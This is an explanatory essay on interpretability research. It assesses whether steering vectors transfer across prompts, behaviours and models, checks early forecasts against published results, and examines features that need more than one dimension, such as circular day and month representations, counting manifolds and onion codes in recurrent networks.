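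## Do steering vectors transfer to new prompts, behaviours and models?

If a model represents a concept along the same direction in every context, a steering vector derived from a few texts should also work on unrelated ones. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls this a key prediction of the linear representation hypothesis. In early 2023, before one research team published its first results on the subject, several people gave probabilities for how well such vectors would work in language models.

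### A vector for cheese

The forecasts came out of work by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and his team on a much simpler network. It has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through random mazes to find cheese. The team ran it on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference between the two sets of activations about halfway through the network. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations in later runs, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

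The cheese vector was computed with the mouse at its starting square and then applied throughout the maze. If it had been used only in the situation it came from, the result would be trivial, because subtracting (cheese − no cheese) from the cheese activations gives exactly the no-cheese activations.

Turner also made a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one of which had a path that came closer to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards that corner, including in other mazes. It also worked when combined with the cheese vector. Vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse on strange routes through larger ones.

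Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not keep it away from the corner. One reader suggested that the top-right vector represents a path to the corner. Adding it would make the network act as if there were a path, but subtracting it would have no effect where there was no path. A later unit that computes ReLU(p), where p is the strength of "path", would behave this way. If p is 0, adding 1 raises the output to 1, while subtracting 1 leaves it at 0. A network can therefore represent something linearly but respond to it non-linearly, which makes steering an imperfect test of the hypothesis.

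### Forecasts for language models

Turner ended his post on the top-right vector by asking readers how well the technique would work in language models. His team had already made some attempts with GPT-2, so only the readers were predicting in advance. He had first put the probability that the technique could quickly change something like a model's tendency to be nice at 60%, then lowered it to 35%, and on 9 March 2023 raised it to 65%.

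Three readers answered every question.

| Question | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for at least one vector | 85% | 90% | 95% | yes |
| Works better in larger models | 55% | 75% | 55% | no comparison published |
| Vectors also work in combination | 70% | 80% | 60% | sometimes |
| Hard to do without substantial damage to the model | 50% | 25% | 25% | no, for the vector tested most closely |
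| The team finds a vector for truth-telling | 50% | 10% | 25% | none reported |
| … for love | 80% | 70% | 70% | yes |
| … for accepting death | 80% | 20% | 70% | unclear |
| … for speaking French | 85% | 80% | 95% | no |

*The outcomes follow from the results that the team published in May 2023.*

The team had planned to settle the questions by its own judgement. Turner did not set up prediction markets, partly because he thought the prices would influence people's answers. A reader created some on Manifold, but no record of their prices or resolutions has been found.

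The forecast that at least one vector would work is *confirmed*. Reader A had specified that such a vector should work across different inputs, as the top-right vector did across mazes. The forecast could have failed, since another reader had given up similar work because editing a model's activations kept breaking its computations, and Reader A thought that a transformer's attention mechanism might cause such a failure.

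The readers did less well on the details. Across the three questions with the clearest outcomes (at least one vector, love and French), their Brier scores were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.33. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of the error comes from their confidence about French.

### Results from GPT-2-XL

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors from ordinary words and phrases. To push GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, towards love, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations just before layer 6. They multiplied the difference by five and added it to the activations for the first few tokens of a new text. After "I hate you because", the unmodified model generated text calling the person a coward, while the steered model continued with "you're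 a wonderful person".

The team printed the best of three attempts for most of its examples and the best of thirty for the one that opened its report. The team disclosed this, but readers still can't tell from the examples how often the vectors work.

In a control test, adding a random vector of the same length as "Anger" minus "Calm" made little visible difference to the text, so the anger vector does not work simply by disturbing the model. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than the random vector did.

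For a larger test, the team made a vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for the word "weddings". GPT-4 wrote summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries, and the team measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The table gives perplexity with each change divided by perplexity without it.

| Change | Wedding sentences | Shipping sentences |
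|---|---|---|
| Add the "weddings" vector before layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Write "weddings" in front of the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector made wedding sentences easier to predict and had almost no effect on the others. It came from a single word, and none of the test sentences were used to make it, so the result demonstrates transfer, though only for one topic. It doesn't show that steering beats prompting, because the prompt tested was so crude that, as the team admits, nobody would write it in practice.

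The vector's precision depended on the layer where it was added and on its strength, set by a coefficient. Before about layer 9, it also made the shipping sentences harder to predict, but between layers 10 and 17 it did not. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model, and the team acknowledges that the larger coefficients in some of its printed examples probably did too. The team's vector for "worst" was less precise. In a test on restaurant reviews, it lowered perplexity most on negative reviews, but also lowered it on neutral and positive ones.

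Many of the pushes were enormous. With a coefficient of 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. GPT-2 rescales each activation to a fixed length before a layer reads it, so about ten elevenths of what the next layer read came from the vector. A coefficient of 2,000 still gave readable text, because beyond a certain point the rescaled activation hardly changes:

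(x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖ approaches v / ‖v‖ as α grows.

This limits the idea that a longer vector means a stronger feature. That may be true of the activation itself, but the next layer's input stops growing. Rescaling doesn't explain everything, though, since one of the wedding vectors ruined the text at a coefficient of only 100, and the team did not know why.

### Part of a vector, and a secret

In the report on GPT-2-XL, Turner also predicted, with 75% confidence, that adding only some of the numbers in the wedding vector would not work. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 numbers, and he reasoned that a vector with half its numbers missing should point in a very different direction. The number of wedding words in the output rose fairly smoothly as the team added more of the vector's numbers. On five of the six prompts, the words appeared only when the team used at least 60% of them.

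The forecast *failed*, and the geometry suggests why. Suppose the wedding vector v spreads its length evenly over all its coordinates. Keeping a fraction f of them gives a vector v′ with

v′ · v = f ‖v‖² and ‖v′‖ = √f ‖v‖,

so the cosine between v′ and v is √f. Half the vector still has a cosine of 0.71 with the whole, compared with a typical 0.025 for a random vector in 1,600 dimensions. If the model reads "wedding" with a dot product, the reading should grow in proportion to f. The linear picture therefore accounts for the result better than Turner's intuition did, but nobody had recorded this reasoning beforehand. It also leaves one oddity unexplained. On the remaining prompt, 70% of the vector produced more wedding words than all of it.

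Tristan Hume had suggested telling a capable model to keep a secret unless it received a password, then looking for a vector that made it reveal the secret in a range of situations. Turner's other forecast gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months. No attempt at the full test has turned up, but that doesn't count against the forecast, which was about what a team could do if it tried.

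### New prompts

Steering that works on prompts similar to the original ones is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* points out that continuous functions look roughly linear over a small enough region, so a small push can have a predictable effect whatever form the representation takes. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that the same direction works throughout the space, and wide transfer requires this to be true. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have extracted the wrong direction.

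Othello-GPT shows how a steering vector could work in some situations and have the opposite effect in others. The network records discs as "mine" or "theirs", so a "white" vector computed only from positions with white to play is the direction for "mine". Adding it with black to play makes the network treat the disc as black. The vector would therefore work perfectly in a test on white's turns, but its average effect on a mixture of turns would be about zero.

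*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that a vector's effect on a language model varied from input to input, and that some behaviours shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended. An average can hide this. If a vector strengthens a behaviour by one unit on 70% of inputs and weakens it by one unit on the other 30%, the average effect is still an increase of 0.4 units.

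A vector computed from a single pair of phrases is also noisy. Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery and others introduced in 2023, instead averages the difference in activations over many pairs of texts, where only one text in each pair shows the behaviour.

Suppose the difference within each pair is the wanted direction, with length 1, plus a perpendicular random part of length 3. With one pair, the cosine between the steering vector and the wanted direction is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Averaging over 100 pairs shrinks the random part to 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.96.

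However, averaging removes only the differences that vary at random from pair to pair. If the texts that show the behaviour are also always more polite, and politeness is equally strong, the cosine between the steering vector and the behaviour's direction can't rise above 0.71, however many pairs there are. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes this problem more generally. If a method recovers the concept directions only up to a linear mixture, each of its steering vectors may change every concept in the mixture. Separating the concepts requires, for each one, pairs that differ only in that concept.

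The same thing had happened in image generators. In 2016, White described a "smile vector" computed from photographs of celebrities. It also made faces less masculine, because the women in the photographs smiled more often than the men. Balancing the sexes in the averages removed this side effect. In this case a direction for smiling did exist, and the first vector was a poor estimate of it.

Changing the form of the answer can affect steering as much as changing the topic. For example, Panickssery's steering against refusal failed in open-ended replies. Some concepts may also have no single steering vector. The interpretability company Goodfire shows that Llama-3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a circle, so no one vector can move every day to the next.

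For new prompts, the prediction is *confirmed in part*. The wedding and top-right vectors worked well outside the situations they came from, which a purely local effect would not explain. But some vectors reverse their effect from one input to another, which a single direction that worked everywhere should not do.

### New behaviours

The method that worked for love and weddings failed for other behaviours that seem no harder. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" made the text angry, but the same words in lower case had little effect, although their vector was about as long. A vector intended to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome produced one completion each about the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. When the team tried to make the model write a special phrase after the word "goose", the model produced gibberish.

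The failure that most surprised the forecasters was in steering the model to write in French. The team made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle", but the steered model wrote in English about an animal called an "appel". The team tried other ideas for about an hour, then gave up.

A reader of the results then had more success with GPT-2-small, the smallest model in the family, by combining 56 vectors from sentences that began in English and ended in French. The model switched to nonsense that looked like French. Without steering, it had responded to a French text with a muddle of French and Spanish, so it probably couldn't write fluent French anyway. This suggests that the original pair of phrases didn't capture a direction that the model had. The evidence is weak because Turner estimated that the combined vectors made up more than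 90% of the activations they were added to. If so, they had mostly overwritten the text instead of adjusting it.

The French forecast failed because the team did not claim a working vector, as the question required. The forecast assumed that two short phrases would isolate the language and that the model could write French, neither of which follows from the linear hypothesis.

Across behaviours in general, the prediction is *confirmed in part*. Refusal is the strongest success, while linear steering methods did rather poorly on the wide range of concepts in AxBench. Based on the calculation above, one way to predict which behaviours will steer well is to check whether the differences between paired texts point in similar directions. If they don't, their average will represent each of them poorly. Even if they do, steering may fail, because the similarity may come from a confounding property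 such as politeness.

### New models

A researcher who moves to a new model can repeat the procedure to compute a new vector or try to reuse the old one. Turner made a forecast about the first approach. Another group had trained 15 maze networks that differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be during training, and his team had studied only one of them. He avoided looking at results from the other 14, then gave an 80% probability that the cheese vector technique would work in at least seven of them.

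He reported that it worked in twelve networks. Another was ambiguous because its mouse rarely went for the cheese, and in the last the mouse never did, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. He judged success by inspecting the mouse's routes and published the forecast at the same time as its outcome, but the forecast was a specific number and could have been wrong. The prediction is *confirmed* for these networks, which had nearly the same task. For language models, the best comparable result is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in every chat model they tried.

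Transferring the vector itself to another model is harder, because the two models may not use the same coordinates. Suppose the second model is a copy of the first, except that it swaps the two numbers in every activation. If the first model represents French along (1, 0), the second represents it along (0, 1), and adding (1, 0) to the second model's activations would change something else. Models of different sizes also don't have the same number of coordinates.

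The researcher therefore needs a translation. One way is to run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix W and a constant vector b so that

y ≈ Wx + b,

where x is the first model's activation and y is the second's. A steering vector is the difference between two activations, so the constant cancels:

(Wx₁ + b) − (Wx₂ + b) = W(x₁ − x₂).

In 2025, Bello and colleagues named the hypothesis that linear maps relate the representations of different models "Linear Representation Transferability". If a matrix W maps one model's representations to another's, a vector v in the first model becomes Wv in the second.

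The claim that a matrix can translate feature directions from one model to another is stronger than the ordinary linear hypothesis, as superposition shows. The earlier toy model stores three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Its three directions add up to zero, so any matrix must map them to vectors that also add up to zero. If a larger model has room to store the same features at right angles, along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), its directions add up to (1, 1, 1). No matrix can therefore translate all three directions correctly, even though both models represent the features linearly.

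Even so, if each text contains exactly one of the three features, some W and b translate every activation without error. But the steering vector for the first feature then becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which gives only two thirds of the intended push and suppresses the other two features. A vector that swaps one feature for another, as "Love" minus "Hate" is meant to do, is translated correctly as (1, −1, 0). Translating from the larger model to the smaller one doesn't cause this problem. A good match between activations is therefore not enough, and researchers also have to check what the translated vector does to the second model's output.

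We found no forecast that predates the first tests of translated vectors, so the verdict for this kind of transfer is *no advance prediction found*.

### Vectors that steer without matching a feature

The write-up of the GPT-2-XL results presents steering as stronger evidence for linear features than probing. However, a footnote cautions that the model need not have a "wedding" direction, even if adding a certain vector reliably produces text about weddings.

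*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) turned that caution into a statistical test. If a steering vector for baseball encodes the concept of baseball, a sparse autoencoder that breaks the vector into features should rank the baseball feature near the top. The test covered 950 concepts from AxBench and CryptoBench, a computer security set. It used 20 combinations of method and layer, with four methods of making steering vectors and five layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

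The matching feature appeared among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts in each of the 20 comparisons, and no rate was significantly better than chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the dictionary had 16,384 entries, a common size, picking 20 at random would find the right one for about 1 out of 950 concepts. A rate of 0.4% is about 4 out of 950. Six would have been significant, which is still below 1%, so a lack of data can't explain the failure.

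Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's output most, and they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from the analytical methods seemed to match the dictionary better, but this was mostly because they contained features for formatting and syntax.

There are good reasons to doubt a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. It misses many concepts, some of its features have bad labels, and it may also be unsuited to decomposing steering vectors. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tried this with contrastive activation addition vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The decompositions were nearly identical for all seven, with the same two features ranked highest, and nearly identical to the decomposition of a vector of zeros.

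The vectors' lengths all fell outside the range of ordinary activations, which gave the constants in the autoencoder too much influence. An entry's strength is ReLU(w · x + b), where x is the input vector and b is the constant. Suppose the entry for sycophancy has b = −1, so that its strength is zero on most texts, and an irrelevant entry has b = 0.5. A short steering vector might give w · x = 0.6 for sycophancy and 0 for the other. The strengths are then ReLU(−0.4) = 0 and ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, the same as for a vector of zeros. Steering vectors also have negative components, such as the "Hate" in "Love" minus "Hate". An autoencoder that sets negative strengths to zero cannot represent this component as a negative strength for "Hate".

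There are also reasons to doubt the steering vectors. We would expect features for formatting and syntax if the texts used to make a vector differed in form as well as in concept. A vector can also steer toward a concept while being nearly orthogonal to that concept's direction. For example, a vector of length 50 with a cosine of only 0.05 with the baseball direction still pushes the activation 2.5 units along that direction, while pushing it much further in other directions. It might also raise the probability of baseball words in the output without changing how the model represents baseball.

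Shukla presents the test as a way to make the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable. The prediction that steering vectors would recover the matching features failed, but it also depended on three assumptions beyond the hypothesis: that the dictionary contained the right feature under the right label, that the autoencoder could break down a steering vector, and that a vector which changes behaviour points along the concept's own direction. The work on refusal had already cast doubt on the third by finding several independent directions that each controlled refusal.

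A positive control would help explain the mismatch. Researchers could scale the dictionary's own direction for baseball to the length of a typical steering vector and run it through the same test. If the autoencoder failed to recover that direction, the problem would lie in the decomposition. If it succeeded, the problem would more likely lie in the steering vectors or the labels.

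## Where did features turn out to need more than one dimension?

Steering vectors and linear probes assume that a feature has a single direction. The best-known exception is the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. Researchers have since reported features that lie along curves or span larger subspaces and, in small networks of an older type, information stored in the length of activation vectors. How much these findings count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of the hypothesis is being tested.

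### Features that cannot be split

A two-dimensional representation may only be two separate one-dimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes lets it be split in either of two ways. The first split divides the coordinates into two groups that vary independently, as latitude and longitude would. The second divides the feature into cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog are an example, since each breed could have its own direction.

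The two-dimensional truth subspace is reducible, but a circle of days is harder to split into one-dimensional features. The seven days can be placed on the circle at angles of 2πk/7, about 51 degrees apart, with each day described by its coordinates along two perpendicular directions.

| Day | k | First reading, cos(2πk/7) | Second reading, sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
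| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first reading is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so we need the second to tell them apart. The two readings are also not independent, because if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

Tilting the first direction by 10 degrees would give all seven days different readings, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. One direction can distinguish the days, but it can't keep them in calendar order. With readings along both directions, moving forward n days is a rotation by 2πn/7, and the same rule works across the end of the week. Sunday is at about 309 degrees, and two more days add about 103. The total, 412 degrees, is the same angle as 52 degrees,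 which is Tuesday's position apart from rounding.

### Circles in the dictionaries

Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that an autoencoder would learn many dictionary entries for a circle, each covering a short arc, rather than rebuild it from two entries, because both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Entries for neighbouring arcs point in similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group them together.

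They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and gave the resulting shapes two scores. The first measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes this amount. The second measures how many points fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

In GPT-2-small, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 groups for irreducibility, though another way of combining the scores dropped the months to 105th. The search also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The team had picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye before scoring them, and it couldn't explain why it found so few other interpretable shapes. The search therefore shows that such features exist but gives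 little evidence of how common they are.

Nobody seems to have predicted these particular circles, although small networks trained only on modular arithmetic had already developed circles, and Bricken and colleagues had speculated about multidimensional features in 2023. Of the work that Engels and colleagues mention, Shai and colleagues (2024) came closest to a successful prediction. They predicted a fractal shape in a small transformer trained on artificial data and then found it.

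### Does the model calculate with the circle?

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but its answers are about as accurate as guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

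For the other two models, the team fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month token. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other information about the named day at that layer and token. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation did. The effect disappeared after the model had copied the day to the final token, around layers 15 to 17.

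The plane found by the dictionary search also worked, although the search had not used the arithmetic questions. In Mistral's layer 8, it was nearly as effective as a plane fitted to those questions. When the team reused both planes at layer 6, only the dictionary plane still worked. The team also moved the activation to points throughout the plane and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

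These experiments are good evidence that the model reads the day in the question from the circle. They don't show that it finds the answer by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses another method. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Researchers copied part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The model also represented sums of 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both lead to September. A rotation around a circle of twelve months would have put them at the same point.

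The addition itself uses other circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. The numbers 4 and 14 share a point on the circle of period 10 but not on the circle of period 20. Just 28 neurons in one layer compute much of the sum, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron adds a vector to one of the planes, and together the vectors point to the angle for the sum.

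The case for multidimensional features still holds after this correction, because the model still calculates with circles, though not the circles of days and months. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, so Mistral 7B may do something else.

### A ring or seven spokes

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah suggested using continuity to distinguish a real multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. For example, if a model's representation of midnight on Tuesday lay between its representations of Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single multidimensional feature.

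Engels and colleagues reported that in Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found such shifts too, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

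They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day, but not as a position on the ring.

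Positions between the days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the model blended the two days equally, the activation would lie half a day from each. But even when sentences gave both days equal weight, activations stayed about 0.2 days from the nearer day's direction. Their radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for sentences that indicated a single day.

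When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the ring in an early layer, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Activations from web text also left gaps between the days, after the team subtracted the shift that the preceding words gave to all seven days alike. They conclude that the ring is really seven separate states. They warn that low sensitivity has not yet been proven to indicate a state the model uses, and that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

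The days of the week could still be described as seven one-dimensional features whose directions lie in the same plane. This would preserve the claim that each feature is a direction, but it fits poorly with superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it, which relies on nearly perpendicular directions. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the unit vectors for neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62. The description is also harder to apply to the circles for numbers, because there the neurons compute the answer by adding vectors within the plane.

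### Counting along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that Olah co-authored, describes a better candidate for a continuous shape. The study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of different lengths, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains. It represents this count along curves that occupy only a few dimensions, and attention heads then twist the curves as part of the calculation.

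Detecting a particular character count with a weighted sum takes more than one dimension, even though counting seems ideally suited to a single direction. If a longer vector along one direction represents a higher count, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the count, so it can't be highest at 40 characters and lower at both 0 and 80. Placing the counts on a curve makes this possible. For example, put 0 at (1, 0), 40 at (0.71, 0.71) and 80 at (0, 1). The dot product with (0.71, 0.71) is then 0.71 for a count of 0, 1 for 40 and 0.71 for 80, so a threshold of 0.9 detects counts near 40.

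The sparse autoencoder features in Claude behave much like such detectors. Each covers a stretch of the curve, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking set-up on publicly available models and also found features with hill-shaped responses. Automatic labels often failed to describe what these features do in counting, which is another reason to distrust a dictionary's labels.

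Researchers call such a curve or surface a representation manifold. According to Gupta and colleagues, Modell and colleagues (2025) formalised the idea by relating the geometry of the activations to the structure of the feature.

Curves also matter for steering. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to reflect the list's mean and spread, and the activations for different means lay along a curve. Pushing an activation in a straight line from one mean towards another changed the predicted mean but also made the predictions more spread out. Moving it along the curve changed the mean and kept the spread nearly constant over some range. Steering vectors may therefore do some of their damage by moving activations in a straight line when the model's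 own activations lie along a curve.

### Hundreds of dimensions for a hierarchy

The largest subspaces reported so far are weaker evidence against single directions than their size suggests. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four models. For each level of a hierarchy, the researchers fitted a linear map from the child's activation to its parent's and varied how many dimensions the map could use. The maps performed best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000.

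But each of these subspaces holds many concepts. The data on places included 263 concepts at one level alone, and the method gives every parent concept its own direction. Even if each concept were one-dimensional, a few hundred of them would fill a subspace of about this size. The researchers did not test whether any feature in it was irreducible. Like the cones of refusal directions, the result shows that a topic can involve many directions, but not that a single feature needs more than one.

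In the same experiments, the maps identified the right parent in Qwen3 14B in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the subject, but edits along the corresponding directions changed the model's answer in only 12% to 55%. The paper suggests that the representations behind this model's answers may not be linear. Another possibility is that the maps found the wrong directions, as often happens when a property can be read but an edit fails.

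### A code that uses length

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that, unlike a circle, can't easily be read with two weighted sums. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and have a single vector as their memory, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30.

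The team first hypothesised, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, that each position in the sequence would have its own linear subspace. They tested this by changing the subspace for a position and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence correctly. When that failed for smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and finally a code in which every position uses the same directions but at a different scale.

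| Numbers in the memory vector | One subspace per token | One subspace per pair | Same directions, different scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

*Success rate of the interventions, averaged over five networks of each size. All the networks could do the task, with at least 95% of sequences right.*

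Csordás and colleagues call the last code an onion. Suppose there are two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and that the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence b, a, b becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.10, 1.01).

The second number in (0.10, 1.01) is larger, so the first token is b. Subtracting (0, 1) leaves (0.10, 0.01), so the next token is a. Subtracting (0.10, 0) leaves (0, 0.01), which gives b again. At each step, the network subtracts the contribution of the token it has just produced and uses what is left to find the next one.

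A linear probe can't read the third token from this vector. The first coordinate is 0, 0.10, 1.00 or 1.10 when the third token is b, and 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11 when it is a. The values for a and b alternate, so no threshold separates them. The second coordinate doesn't help because it is always 1.11 minus the first. In the real networks, the scales also differed between coordinates, so the code was less tidy. When the networks' vectors had 64 numbers, linear and non-linear probes both failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed the layers one at a time was almost perfect.

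The evidence for the onion in the small networks is that the intervention in the right-hand column of the table succeeded and the linear interventions failed. The success alone would not be enough, because the same intervention also worked on large networks that do have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think the code saves space, since 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations. But space can't be the whole explanation, because equally small networks used linear subspaces when they did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence.

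No one has demonstrated anything comparable in transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could appear there, because language models also fit a great many features into a limited space, but they did not test this. Onions would be less useful in a transformer because its attention heads can read the separate activations of earlier tokens. Most transformers, like GPT-2, also rescale activations, which hides their overall length but preserves the relative sizes of their parts.

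Length may still carry some information in transformers, though this is far from a case of tokens stored in layers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that length seems to encode how deeply a word is nested in the grammar of its sentence, and that it affects how strongly later steps process the activation. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis for models that use LayerNorm, a type of rescaling, and says it may not apply to others.

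### Was the broader definition a revision?

Olah's July 2024 note required only that features add and scale. It appeared after the circular features were reported and a month before the GRU result. Whether it was a clarification or a retreat depends on what people had claimed earlier.

In the 2022 passage that Olah quotes, Elhage and colleagues wrote that in a linear representation each feature "has a corresponding representation direction", which fairly clearly means one direction per feature. Engels and colleagues also say the hypothesis "historically" claimed that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and Csordás and colleagues attribute the one-dimensional claim to the 2022 paper.

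However, the 2022 paper's promise of an appendix suggests that Olah and his coauthors did not think multidimensional features would refute the hypothesis. Olah called his explanation "very overdue" and said he was not at all confident that his new definition would last either. So he changed the written definition, but probably not his view of what was important. Engels and colleagues also changed their paper's title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and they now agree that their circles are linear in the broader sense.

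Olah's broader definition of "direction" does not resolve the objection in Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis, from the same year. Smith doubted that the rule covers every feature, and Olah still wanted it to. Lee and colleagues list both the circles and the onions as counterexamples to the strong form, but only the onions are counterexamples under Olah's definition.

Olah also considered adding a condition similar to what Garg and colleagues later called linear accessibility, but left it out. The onion representation fails that condition too, because no linear probe could decode the later tokens.

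### What adding and scaling still forbid

Under the scaling rule, a longer vector must mean more of the same thing. The onion breaks this rule. Its vectors do add up, but shrinking the vector for "b in first place" to a tenth of its length turns it into "b in second place". If Olah's version is a claim about all neural networks, this counterexample disproved it within a month.

The prediction about scaling has fared better in transformers. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues found roughly the geometry that Olah's definition implies, in which length represents intensity and angle represents meaning. Less certain sentences moved activations towards the centre along a day's spoke, and changing the day changed the angle. The researchers were testing continuity rather than Olah's definition, so they had no reason to look for a result that favoured it. The evidence covers only one concept, and this interpretation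 assumes that a less certain "Monday" is a weaker one.

The rule about adding ought to forbid interactions. For two features, the activations should satisfy

x(both) − x(first only) − x(second only) + x(neither) = 0.

If "French" alone moves the activation by (1.8, 2.4) and "question" alone moves it by (0.8, −0.6), a French question should move it by the sum, (2.6, 1.8). A result of (2.6, 3.0) would break the rule.

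Such results exist, but a defender of the hypothesis can explain them in two ways. The exclusive-or combinations that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B make this expression differ from zero, but the defender can answer that each combination is an additional feature with its own direction. Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations for different means and spreads were not the sum of a curve for the mean and a curve for the spread. The sum fitted well near its starting point but badly at the extremes. The defender can answer that mean and spread form a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues' definition supports this answer, since under it two properties that don't separate count as one irreducible feature.

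Because both answers are available, no result could contradict the rule. It becomes a testable prediction only if researchers name the features and limit how many dimensions each may have before they measure the combinations. Engels and colleagues' version of the hypothesis partly does this by requiring many low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, but it doesn't specify how many dimensions count as low.

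For transformers, the broader version is therefore *confirmed in part*. This verdict is based on scaling, because no one has yet tested adding with features fixed in advance. The circles don't count as evidence for the broader version, since Olah wrote the new definition to allow for them.

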